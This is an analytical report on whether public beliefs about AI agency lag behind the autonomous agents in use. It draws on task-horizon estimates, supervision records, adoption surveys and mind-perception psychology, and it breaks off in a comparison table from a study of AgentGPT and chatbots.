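# Will public perception of AI agency lag behind the autonomous agents in use?

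## What a lag in perception means

Perception lag is the delay between a change in the technology people use and the matching change in what the public believes about it. In the first years after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, most users of AI products used chat assistants, which reply to messages and leave any action to the user. Companies now also sell AI agents, which use software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal without approval of each step. People who still think of AI as a chat assistant may misjudge what an agent does with their accounts and money, and they may ask for less oversight than they would if they knew.

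Booking a flight shows the difference between a chat assistant and an agent. In Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI turns searches to sales*, a reporter describes using Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, in both ways. The reporter first asked for flights and got a conversational reply with the results. A chat assistant would have stopped there, and the reporter would have had to go to the airline's website, choose a fare, enter the passenger's details and pay. Instead, the reporter told Comet's agent to book one of the flights on Southwest's site. The agent selected the flight and fare class, filled in the personal details, paused for a check as the reporter had asked, and then bought the ticket with the credit card stored in the reporter's loyalty account.

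An agent does much more than a chatbot between one human decision and the next, and a misunderstanding has worse consequences. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) point out in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* that a user who words a request to a chatbot badly may need another turn to correct it. The same request to an agent can start a long run of steps, some of them irreversible, before the user notices anything wrong.

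Many products fall in between. Google's AI Mode compares flights but leaves the traveller to buy the ticket elsewhere. For hotels, it takes the customer through to payment in a few taps, as Byers explains in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (2026). OpenAI's "dots", personal agents launched in September 2026, go further than Comet did. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can keep working after the user leaves the chat, as Keverenge reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The agent begins this task unprompted, and the user makes a decision partway through.

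Users see little on the screen to warn them of any of this. When OpenAI added an agent to ChatGPT in 2025, its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, presented it as an advantage that users could move from conversation to requesting actions within the same chat.

### Autonomy and perceived agency

Researchers have no standard definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and also find it among the leading companies. OpenAI stresses completing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic, which makes Claude, stresses a language model that directs its own process and tool use. The definition above is compatible with both.

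Autonomy here means how much a system does between one human decision and the next. It depends on the system and its permissions, and it differs from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice, since a developer using the same model and tools can give the user any of five roles: an operator who drives the work, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same distinction to organisations, with one scale for what an agent can do and another for how much the organisation lets it do alone.

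Perceived agency is how far people believe that a system plans, chooses and pursues goals. It is a fact about the people, but some authors use "agency" for a trait of the machine, which can cause confusion. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, uses "AI agency" for what allows a person to set an end goal and leave the means to the system, as a passenger does with a driverless taxi. In this report, the taxi's freedom to pick its own manoeuvres is autonomy, and whether the passenger thinks the taxi *wants* to get there is a matter of perceived agency.

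Perceived agency can change even when the system does not. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 participants read descriptions of an AI as autonomous, as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both or as neither. Calling the AI sentient raised its perceived autonomy more than calling it autonomous raised its perceived sentience. The descriptions were short, so the experiments show how wording can affect belief but do not measure what the public thinks. Still, they suggest that a news story about a chatbot's supposed feelings could lead readers to think the chatbot does more unsupervised. Psychologists who study mind perception, the judgement that something has mental capacities, therefore distinguish perceived agency from perceived experience, the belief that a system can feel.

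### Four beliefs that can move at different speeds

"Public perception of AI agents" covers at least four things: whether people have heard of agents, whether they know roughly how agents work (for instance, that an agent logs into websites and keeps working after the chat window closes), whether they ascribe goals or feelings to agents, and what they think agents should be allowed to do.

People can hear about agents from an advertisement, but learning how they work takes longer, even for people who use AI a lot. Shome and colleagues' 31 participants were mostly frequent users of chatbots and similar tools, but none had used an agent. They tried two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on tasks such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides. Operator sometimes asked the user to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, and participants misread this as a request to make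 the slides themselves. One complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me". Some participants typed in only the first step of a task, expecting to go through the rest one step at a time, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others expected too little of the agent. One thought it would need source material for a slide deck and was surprised when it did the research itself.

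The tendency to see AI as human-like can change quickly in the meantime. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) collected more than 12,000 responses from Americans over twelve months and found that the human-likeness in their metaphors for AI rose by 34%.

People can form views about what AI agents should be allowed to do without knowing or believing much else about them. In November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking its flights. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* gives the reasons as security risks and a possible breach of federal rules. A traveller can support or oppose the ban without knowing how an agent fills in a form or believing that it has goals. This is consistent with experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, in which describing an AI as autonomous made AI in general seem more threatening but left people's policy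 preferences unchanged.

### The gap and the lag

For a belief to lag, there has to be something for it to lag behind. Take a trait of the systems in use that somebody can put a number on, such as the length of task an agent completes without human approval, and call its value at time t A(t). Let P(t) be the public's average estimate of the same quantity at the same time. The perception gap is the difference between them:

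gap(t) = A(t) − P(t)

The perception lag, written τ (the Greek letter tau), is how far back one has to go to find systems that match the public's picture:

P(t) = A(t − τ)

So the gap comes in hours and the lag in years. It is easy to run the two together, but they behave differently when the technology is growing. Suppose A grows exponentially at rate g. Then A(t − τ) equals A(t) multiplied by e^(−gτ), and subtracting that from A(t) gives

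gap(t) = A(t)(1 − e^(−gτ))

If the growth rate and the lag both stay constant, so does the part in brackets, and the gap grows in proportion to A(t). So even if the public stays exactly two years behind, its error in hours keeps growing.

Suppose the length of task doubles every year and the lag is two years. Then g is ln 2, about 0.69 a year, and e^(−gτ) works out at ½ × ½, or a quarter. The public always pictures a quarter of the real figure. Starting from an agent that handles one-hour tasks (an invented number), the gap develops like this:

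| Year | Real task length, A | Public's estimate, P | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 1 | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 3 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |

The size of the gap depends as much on how fast the trait grows as on how slowly the public learns. If a trait grows by 5% a year, people who are two years behind still picture about 91% of its current level, and hardly anyone would notice. If it doubles every six months, the same lag leaves them picturing a sixteenth. To keep the gap in hours from widening, the lag would have to roughly halve each time A doubled. If growth stopped, the public would catch up two years later without learning any faster.

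Solving the formula for the lag gives τ = ln(A/P)/g. If a survey found that people's average estimate was an eighth of the true figure, and the trait was doubling every year, the lag would be three years.

This is a simplification. τ may not be constant, since beliefs may stay the same for years and then change suddenly. An average can also mislead. Suppose agents run on their own for one hour. If nine people in ten think agents don't run on their own at all and the tenth thinks they run for ten hours, the average estimate is one hour and the gap is zero, although everyone is wrong.

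Whether perception lags also depends on which measure of agency it is compared with, so any claim about a lag has to specify the trait. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, stops to ask something or gets interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Someone who thought Claude Code worked for under a minute at a time would have been right about the typical run but badly wrong about the longest ones. Ability is another trait, with its own measure. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person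 nearly five hours. That figure measures how hard the tasks are for people, and a model may finish them much sooner.

The gap can also be negative, when people ascribe more to a system than it has. If task length doubles every year, a public that pictured twice the real length would be one year ahead, and τ would be minus one. According to Pauketat and colleagues, experts agree that sentient AI does not exist today, while many laypeople believe that it already does or will before 2030. If the experts are right, AI has never been sentient, so no earlier date matches the public's picture and the gap cannot be measured as a lag. The same person can be behind on what agents do and ahead on what they feel, and a single score for "perception of AI" would let the two errors cancel out. There is no true value for what agents should be allowed to do, so one can ask only whether people have today's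 systems in mind when they answer.

### Is there a fact for the public to lag behind?

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, would reject the premise of this comparison, at least where it concerns agency. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, as they interact, rather than something an individual system has more or less of. The attribution varies with the observer and the situation. On their account, agency involves both flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame and having rights and duties. All six of the influential 1990s definitions of software agents they examined included control, but only one included any element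 of accountability. They conclude that talk of AI's "increasing agency" makes no sense. They also think such talk suits companies, which may want the blame for a failure to fall on the "agent" instead of on whoever built it.

If AI has only the agency that people attribute to it, the public cannot be behind on how much agency it has. This is a serious objection to any study that treats perceived agency as a measure of some true level inside the machine, and a good reason to write "perceived agency" rather than shortening it to "agency".

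Disagreement about what agency is matters much less for the lag as defined above, because A(t) stands for a measurable part of autonomy. Researchers can record how many minutes pass before a human steps in, and the share of sessions in which users let every action through without review. Anthropic found that this share was roughly 20% among newer users of Claude Code and over 40% among those with 750 sessions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, without running the agent itself. None of these methods requires deciding whether the system has intentions or whether anyone could hold it to account.

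Timaite and Castelle are wary of "autonomy" too, and doubt that it is an intrinsic capacity of anything. But they concede that existing scales of AI autonomy are arguably relational, since they rank systems by how much control a human keeps. Anthropic takes a largely similar view, describing autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises it. The same model can run for an hour in one office and stop for approval every few seconds in another. A(t) therefore has to be measured from records of how people use these systems rather than from a model's test scores.

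Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the field has no standard way of grading autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as having several dimensions, which also depend on where the system is deployed. Public perception may therefore lag more on some dimensions than on others. For example, people might learn whether agents can spend money sooner than they learn how long agents work alone.

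## How far AI in use has moved from answering to acting

Measuring how far the public is behind requires figures for the systems themselves. Researchers and companies publish numbers on several things related to autonomy: how long a task an agent can complete, how often a person approves its actions, how long it runs unattended, what it has permission to do, and how much computing power exists to run agents. These numbers have not grown at the same rate, and the best-known one does not measure autonomy.

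### Length of task

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. The length is the time a human expert needs. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to try them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. If t is the human time and h the 50% horizon, the curve can take this form:

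p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. For p to reach 80%, (t/h)^β must be 1/4, so if β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

The estimates have risen quickly. METR gives the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for two of Anthropic's Claude models. The latest estimate comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's main results secondhand.

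| Model | METR added or reported it | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, task length grew about seventeenfold in fifteen months, doubling about every 3.75 months. That is close to the 3.6 months in Faisal's account, although METR changed its set of tasks during that period. At Faisal's rate, a public one year behind would picture tasks about a tenth as long as the current ones.

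Growth at that rate surprises specialists too. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year and put the chance of passing 40 hours at about one in five. By early March the forecast felt "much too conservative" to her.

The level is much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) warned in January that its suite had few tasks the newest models could not do, and by May its results page described anything above 16 hours as unreliable. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times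 could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour estimate could mean anything from 5 to 28 hours.

The same multiple of task length can also bring very different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

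METR points out that a time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person used for comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. When METR added tasks that need judgement, such as designing a test for AI models, none of the AI-designed tests was good enough for its staff to use, according to Faisal.

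In ordinary work, the tasks AI can reliably complete are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google released on their own internal use. For tasks completed with 80% success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the real figures as about 16 minutes and 9 minutes, which implies extrapolations of around nine hours and six hours. The internal tasks are AI research, which is harder than booking a hotel, and the comparison depends on how Naam converts one score into another. Even so, someone who would not leave an AI alone with an afternoon of messy office work may understand its abilities better than someone who has read only the headline about the working week. A survey that scored the first person as "behind" would be using the wrong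 figure as its standard.

### Approvals and unattended runs

Records of how people supervise agents come closer to measuring autonomy as defined here. In the most detailed records, Anthropic's for Claude Code, experienced users allowed every action about twice as often as newer users.

Approval rates count every action equally, which is a serious weakness. Suppose the agent that booked the reporter's Southwest flight made forty clicks and paused once, before paying. The reporter would have approved 2.5% of its actions, including the only one that cost money. Another user could approve all forty without reading any of them and would look like a far stricter supervisor. The rate also drops when an agent splits the same job into more steps, even though the person has just as much control.

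The length of an agent's unattended runs is easy to measure but can misrepresent its autonomy. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, which end in January 2026, put a typical run at under a minute and the rarest at over 45 minutes. They predate the jump in task length from 5 hours to a working week, so today's longest runs may be much longer. But runs need not have grown in proportion to task length, because an agent that does the same job twice as fast has a run half as long, and so appears less autonomous. An agent that watches a shop's prices for three weeks has a very long run but does almost nothing. Ten agents working in parallel for six minutes do an hour of unsupervised work, but the measured run is only six minutes.

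Both sets of figures also come from programmers using one company's tool. Programmers can test and undo an agent's work, so it is reasonable for them not to watch it the whole time. People may not supervise a shopping agent in the same way.

### Permissions

Permissions are the accounts, files and payment methods an agent can reach, and the actions it may take there without asking. They limit what the agent can do, and that may matter more to the public than how long it runs or how many clicks it makes. An agent that works for six hours in a folder of test files can do less damage than one with access to a bank account for ten seconds.

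AI actions have no natural unit, so the available figures count people who have let AI do a particular task. EY, a consultancy that sells AI services, found in its survey *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical* (2026) that 10% of respondents had used an AI agent to buy products for them, and 11% let AI refill shopping carts or manage banking tasks automatically.

Such counts can be too high or too low. A person may grant a permission that the agent never uses, and a third party can block one that the user has granted, as United Airlines did when it banned agents from making bookings. Permissions can also be wider than the user intended. In the Southwest booking, access to the reporter's loyalty account also gave the agent access to the card stored in it. A traveller who thinks of a login as a way to collect points may not notice that it also gives the agent a way to pay.

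### Computing capacity for agents

Another measure of the change is how many agents the world's chips could run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 estimate for the research group Epoch AI, combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip handles agents' work. Capacity for agentic inference, which means running trained models to do agents' work, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A given amount of raw computing power therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agents' work as a year earlier. Epoch built the index because gains in inference performance can be much larger than a chip's calculating speed suggests, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

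Growth of 4.6 times a year is a doubling about every five and a half months. This figure measures supply rather than use, and Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI computing goes to things other than agents, including image generation and the recommender systems that choose what people see online. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If so, capacity is holding back the use of AI, and the 4.6 figure is a better guide to how fast agents' work could grow than to how fast people want it to grow.

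*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models. It counts each agent as one continuously running session. Together, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees; the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Much of that total comes from longer hours, since a continuous session runs 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40. Li and Bye acknowledge that there may not be enough demand for all these agents. The estimate also doesn't distinguish sessions in which a person approves every step from those that nobody watches.

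Of these measures, capacity is the one the public is least likely to come across and the one least related to what any one agent may do. It matters to the question of lag because it shows how quickly the number of agents could outgrow people's experience of them.

### Who has used one

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. ChatGPT use had risen to 44%, from 34% a year earlier, and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks.

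Questions about AI in general produce higher figures. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 62% of respondents to a US survey in November 2025 used AI at least occasionally in their personal lives, and 21% used it daily. Neither survey reported how many people had let an AI act for them.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) came closer. It surveyed American adults in April about 23 uses of AI. Sixty percent had used it to look up the answer to a question, 30% to summarise text, 20% to write an email and 11% for help with coding. Some of the coding may well have involved agents. But every item on the list describes something a chat assistant could do, and none covers AI booking, buying or sending anything by itself.

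In EY's survey of 18,152 people in 23 markets, 16% said that in the previous six months they had used AI that acts without human intervention. This is best treated as a rough figure. EY advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in showing that autonomous AI has arrived. The survey's examples of such AI include self-driving cars and taxis, which 9% had used and which most people would not call AI agents. Respondents might also have counted standing grocery orders that need little or no AI.

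Use of autonomous AI also varies widely between countries. In the eight markets that EY calls pioneers, among them India, the Chinese mainland and Brazil, 24% had used it. The overall average was 16%, and EY gave every market equal weight, so Denmark counts as much as India. The other fifteen markets, which include the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, must therefore average about 12%.

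Compared with Pew's finding that half of American adults use chatbots, that figure would make chatbot users about four times as common as people who have let an AI act for them, though the comparison mixes countries and questions. Within EY's own survey, 84% had used AI of some kind, about five times the share who had used autonomous AI. EY's definition is broad, so it probably counts too many people as agent users. Most people who use AI, then, still use it to get answers rather than to act for them.

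### Agents that few people see

Agents are well ahead of chatbots when use is measured by computing work instead of by number of people. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), written for the semiconductor analysts SemiAnalysis, states that agentic work now dominates commercial AI model traffic. At OpenAI, enterprise spending on agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. A small group of heavy users, mostly at companies, can produce this result while the typical user still asks AI simple questions.

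Much of the growth is inside the companies that make AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Outsiders seldom see this work in detail. METR's evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but it limits what the public can learn.

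If an agent rewrites part of a banking app overnight, customers can see whether the app works, but not whether an agent or a human programmer changed it. Similarly, a customer who asks for a refund and gets it an hour later cannot tell whether an employee approved it, a fixed rule did, or an agent read the complaint, checked the order and made the payment. If it was an agent, the customer may still remember the exchange as a chat.

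People are not good at telling from a product how it was made, and better technology makes this harder. Epoch AI reports that US adults correctly identified AI-generated images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to chance. A viewer can at least inspect an image for clues, but a customer can't tell from the amount of a refund whether a person or an AI approved it.

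This limits how much people can learn by observation, and a small calculation shows by how much. Let a be the share of all AI work that agents do, and v the share of agents' work that people see and recognise for what it is. Assume that people recognise all chat as chat. Then the share of agents' work among the AI work they recognise is

seen = av / (av + 1 − a)

Suppose agents do 80% of AI's work, and people recognise 5% of that and all of the rest (these numbers are invented). Agents then make up 0.04 out of 0.24, or about 17%, of the work people see. A careful observer who generalised fairly from experience would conclude that AI mostly answers questions, even though most of its work is acting. If agents' true share had been 50% a year earlier, their visible share would have been about 5%. The public would have noticed the change but been badly wrong about its size.

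More experience with chatbots doesn't fix this, because it makes people more confident in a picture of AI based on chatbots. The picture improves only if v rises, either because people start using agents themselves or because somebody tells them where agents are at work. In mathematics, for example, readers can't tell from the theorems whether AI was used, but some mathematicians disclose it in their acknowledgements. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

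Opportunities to see agents are also uneven. In NORC's survey, 74% of people with a bachelor's degree used AI at work at least occasionally, compared with 38% of those with a high school education or less. Programmers watch agents work every day, so they may change their view of AI long before people whose jobs never involve agents. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, about half of American adults did not use even chatbots, and about seven in ten of these non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. That group, roughly 35% of all American adults, will have to learn what agents do from the news, from other people, or from an agent they don't recognise as one.

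## How people come to see goals and agency in a machine

Someone who has never heard of AI agents may still come across one, and will judge whether it has goals from the cues it gives. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1940s, mainly with moving shapes, animals and robots. Their work supports two opposite expectations about AI agents. If people respond mostly to conversation and signs of emotion, an agent that works silently will seem to have less agency than a chatbot that does far less. If they respond mostly to the pursuit of goals, they will recognise AI agents as agents soon after encountering them.

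### Seeing goals in moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a part that opens and shuts like a door. Asked to write down what happened, only one woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". All the others saw living things, usually people and in two cases birds, and nineteen told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, she hides in a room from the winner, and she escapes when the loser gets the door open.

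Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked what each one was like. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "bad-tempered" or "bully". Their judgements depended on how the shapes moved. The small triangle and the disc seemed to be a pair because they came and went together, and the large triangle probably seemed strong more because it won the fight than because of its size. Of a further 44 students who saw the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, but they disagreed much more about the story. Movement was enough to make people see agency, but they needed to see the events in the right order to agree on the goals.

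The shapes had no faces and did not speak, so people do not need conversation to see goals in something. But the students could watch every move, whereas an agent that rewrites files on a distant server gives its user nothing to watch.

The speed at which something moves also affects how much of a mind people see in it. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, had 240 people rate how fast animals, plants and a rock move and how much each seems to have a mind. The more a thing's speed differed from a human's, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three samples. In a second experiment, 63 students watched films of robots, animations and action figures at three speeds. The figures seemed to have more of a mind at roughly human speed than when they moved much slower or faster. Speed explained about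 15% of the variation in the ratings (η² = 0.15).

Participants in those experiments did not judge software. If the bias extends to software, it would make people less likely to see agency in AI agents, which tend to work either much faster than a person or much more slowly, as when an agent watches a shop's prices for three weeks. A chatbot that takes turns in a conversation comes closer to a human pace.

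### The intentional stance

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of making sense of a complex system. The physical stance explains behaviour by its mechanism, the design stance by what the system is for, and the intentional stance by agency and intention. Someone taking the physical stance towards an agent that claims a refund after a price cut would see a set of chips doing arithmetic. Someone taking the design stance would see a product for saving customers money, while someone taking the intentional stance would see an agent that wants the refund and knows the shop's policy.

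People use the intentional stance because it takes little effort and works well. As Morewedge and colleagues point out, someone at a picnic can predict a dog's behaviour more easily by assuming it wants the sandwich than by building a mathematical model of the dog. Theriault and Young (2014) describe perceived agency as roughly what people attribute to something when they take the intentional stance towards it.

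People can take this stance without holding any view about whether the machine has a mind. A customer who says "it's trying to get my money back" may only be using a convenient way to predict what the agent will do next, and might tell a survey that software has no goals. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes that in research on robots, most indirect signs of mind perception, such as how people predict a robot's behaviour, do not match what people say when asked directly whether it has a mind. Almost all the evidence about AI comes from asking people directly.

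### Two dimensions of mind

The standard way of measuring how people perceive minds goes back to Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). They collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot, Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one mental capacity, such as feeling pain. Gray and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together.

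The capacities fell into two groups, experience and agency. Experience covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation. Agency covered seven (self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought) and accounted for 8%. A character could rate high on one and low on the other, as God did, with a great deal of agency and little experience. Respondents' views on which character more deserved punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22).

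This list of agency capacities is a problem for research on AI agents because a chat assistant could score high on "agency" without ever doing anything outside the chat window. It displays memory, communication and apparent thought in nearly every conversation, and can seem to recognise emotions too. Later researchers have also disagreed about the number of dimensions, proposing one, three or five. According to Pauketat and colleagues, one three-dimensional version splits agency into planning and other cognitive capacities such as self-control. Planning is much more relevant to how people perceive AI agents, so a finding about "agency" is hard to interpret without knowing which questions people answered.

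### Social rules and the wish to predict

People often respond to computers as they would to a person who behaved the same way, a finding that Morewedge and colleagues credit to a 1996 book by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. For example, they may be polite to a computer even though they know it has no feelings. Chen and colleagues add that people ascribe more human traits to technology that looks human, acts politely, or is merely described as if it were a person.

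In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain when people see human traits in nonhuman things and when they don't. The first is that people know far more about humans than about other things, so they reason from the human case until they have a better basis. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict what is around them. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for company.

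Effectance motivation is strongest when a thing misbehaves. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a driver who just drives off if the car starts, but gets angry at it and attributes a mind to it if it doesn't. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) found that unpredictability makes people anthropomorphise more. Harris (2020) suggests that people do this because blaming the fault on the thing's mind lets them keep a sense of control over it.

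The motives to predict and to form an alliance also direct attention to different parts of a mind. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) asked Americans to imagine working for a government agency that dealt with an enemy country. Some had to predict the country's next move, and others had to form an alliance with it. In one experiment, 224 participants divided $100 million between teams that would study the country's capacity for planning and purpose and teams that would study its capacity for emotion and feeling. Those who had to predict spent about $66 million on planning and purpose, compared with about $60 million for those who had to form an alliance, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In another experiment, 77 people ranked the capacities instead, and d was 0.71.

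These experiments were about countries, and they measured what people wanted to know rather than what they believed. Still, they suggest that how people use an AI product affects what they see in it. People who have given an agent a credit card have a reason to think about its goals, while people who talk to a chatbot when they are lonely have more reason to think about its feelings.

### Two rival predictions

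The *social-cue prediction* is based on findings about human-like technology. If people see agency in technology that converses, behaves like a human and expresses emotion, they should see more of it in a chatbot than in a silent agent. Even if companies moved most of their AI from answering questions to taking actions, the public would still think of the chatbot as the AI with a will of its own, and perception would lag behind the agents in use.

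The *goal-pursuit prediction* draws on the examples of Heider and Simmel's shapes and the car that won't start. If people see agency in behaviour that pursues a goal, especially unexpected behaviour, they should see it in AI agents at once. An agent that works around a broken website to finish a booking gives far more evidence of a goal than a chatbot that writes a sympathetic paragraph.

A simple formula shows what the disagreement is about. Let s be the strength of a system's social cues and g the amount of goal pursuit that people notice in it, and suppose

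perceived agency = a·s + b·g

where a and b are the weights people give to each. Give a chatbot s = 8 and g = 2, and an agent s = 1 and g = 8 (all four numbers are invented). The agent seems more agentic when

b(8 − 2) > a(8 − 1)

that is, when b is more than about 1.17 times a. The social-cue prediction says that b is smaller than this, and the goal-pursuit prediction says that it is larger.

But g counts only what people notice. If they notice a quarter of what the agent does, its g drops from 8 to 2, the same as the chatbot's. The left side of the inequality is then zero, and the chatbot seems more agentic no matter how much weight people give to goals. So the goal-pursuit prediction could be right about how people judge agency, and people could still be slow to recognize it in agents if most agents work out of sight.

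Reliable agents pose another problem for the goal-pursuit prediction, which combines two cues, goal pursuit and surprise, that need not occur together. An agent that always does exactly what its user expects pursues goals without surprising anyone. Like a car that starts reliably, it may give people no reason to think about a mind.

### Planning machines and talking machines

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test because it included both an agent and several chatbots. The study recruited 975 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw 13 entities from a set of 26, which consisted of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, such as a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Participants read a two-sentence description of each entity, looked at a picture and answered questions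 on a scale from 0 to 100. Two questions measured agency by asking how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. Another two measured experience by asking about pain and pleasure.

The agent was AgentGPT, a program that breaks an instruction into subtasks and carries them out. The comparison below gives its results and those of some other systems relative to ChatGPT's. "Small" means a difference of less than 0.5 standard deviations, and "medium" means 0.5 to 0.8.

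| System | Main purpose in the description | Agency, against ChatGPT | Experience, against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGPT | carries out tasks autonomously | higher (small) | no significant difference |
| Cicero | negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy | higher (small) | no significant difference |
| Replika | gives companionship and emotional support | no significant difference | higher (small) |
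| Sophia | humanoid robot that talks and gestures | higher (small) | higher (small) |
| Jennie | robot puppy that gives comfort | lowest of all 14 AI systems | higher (medium) |

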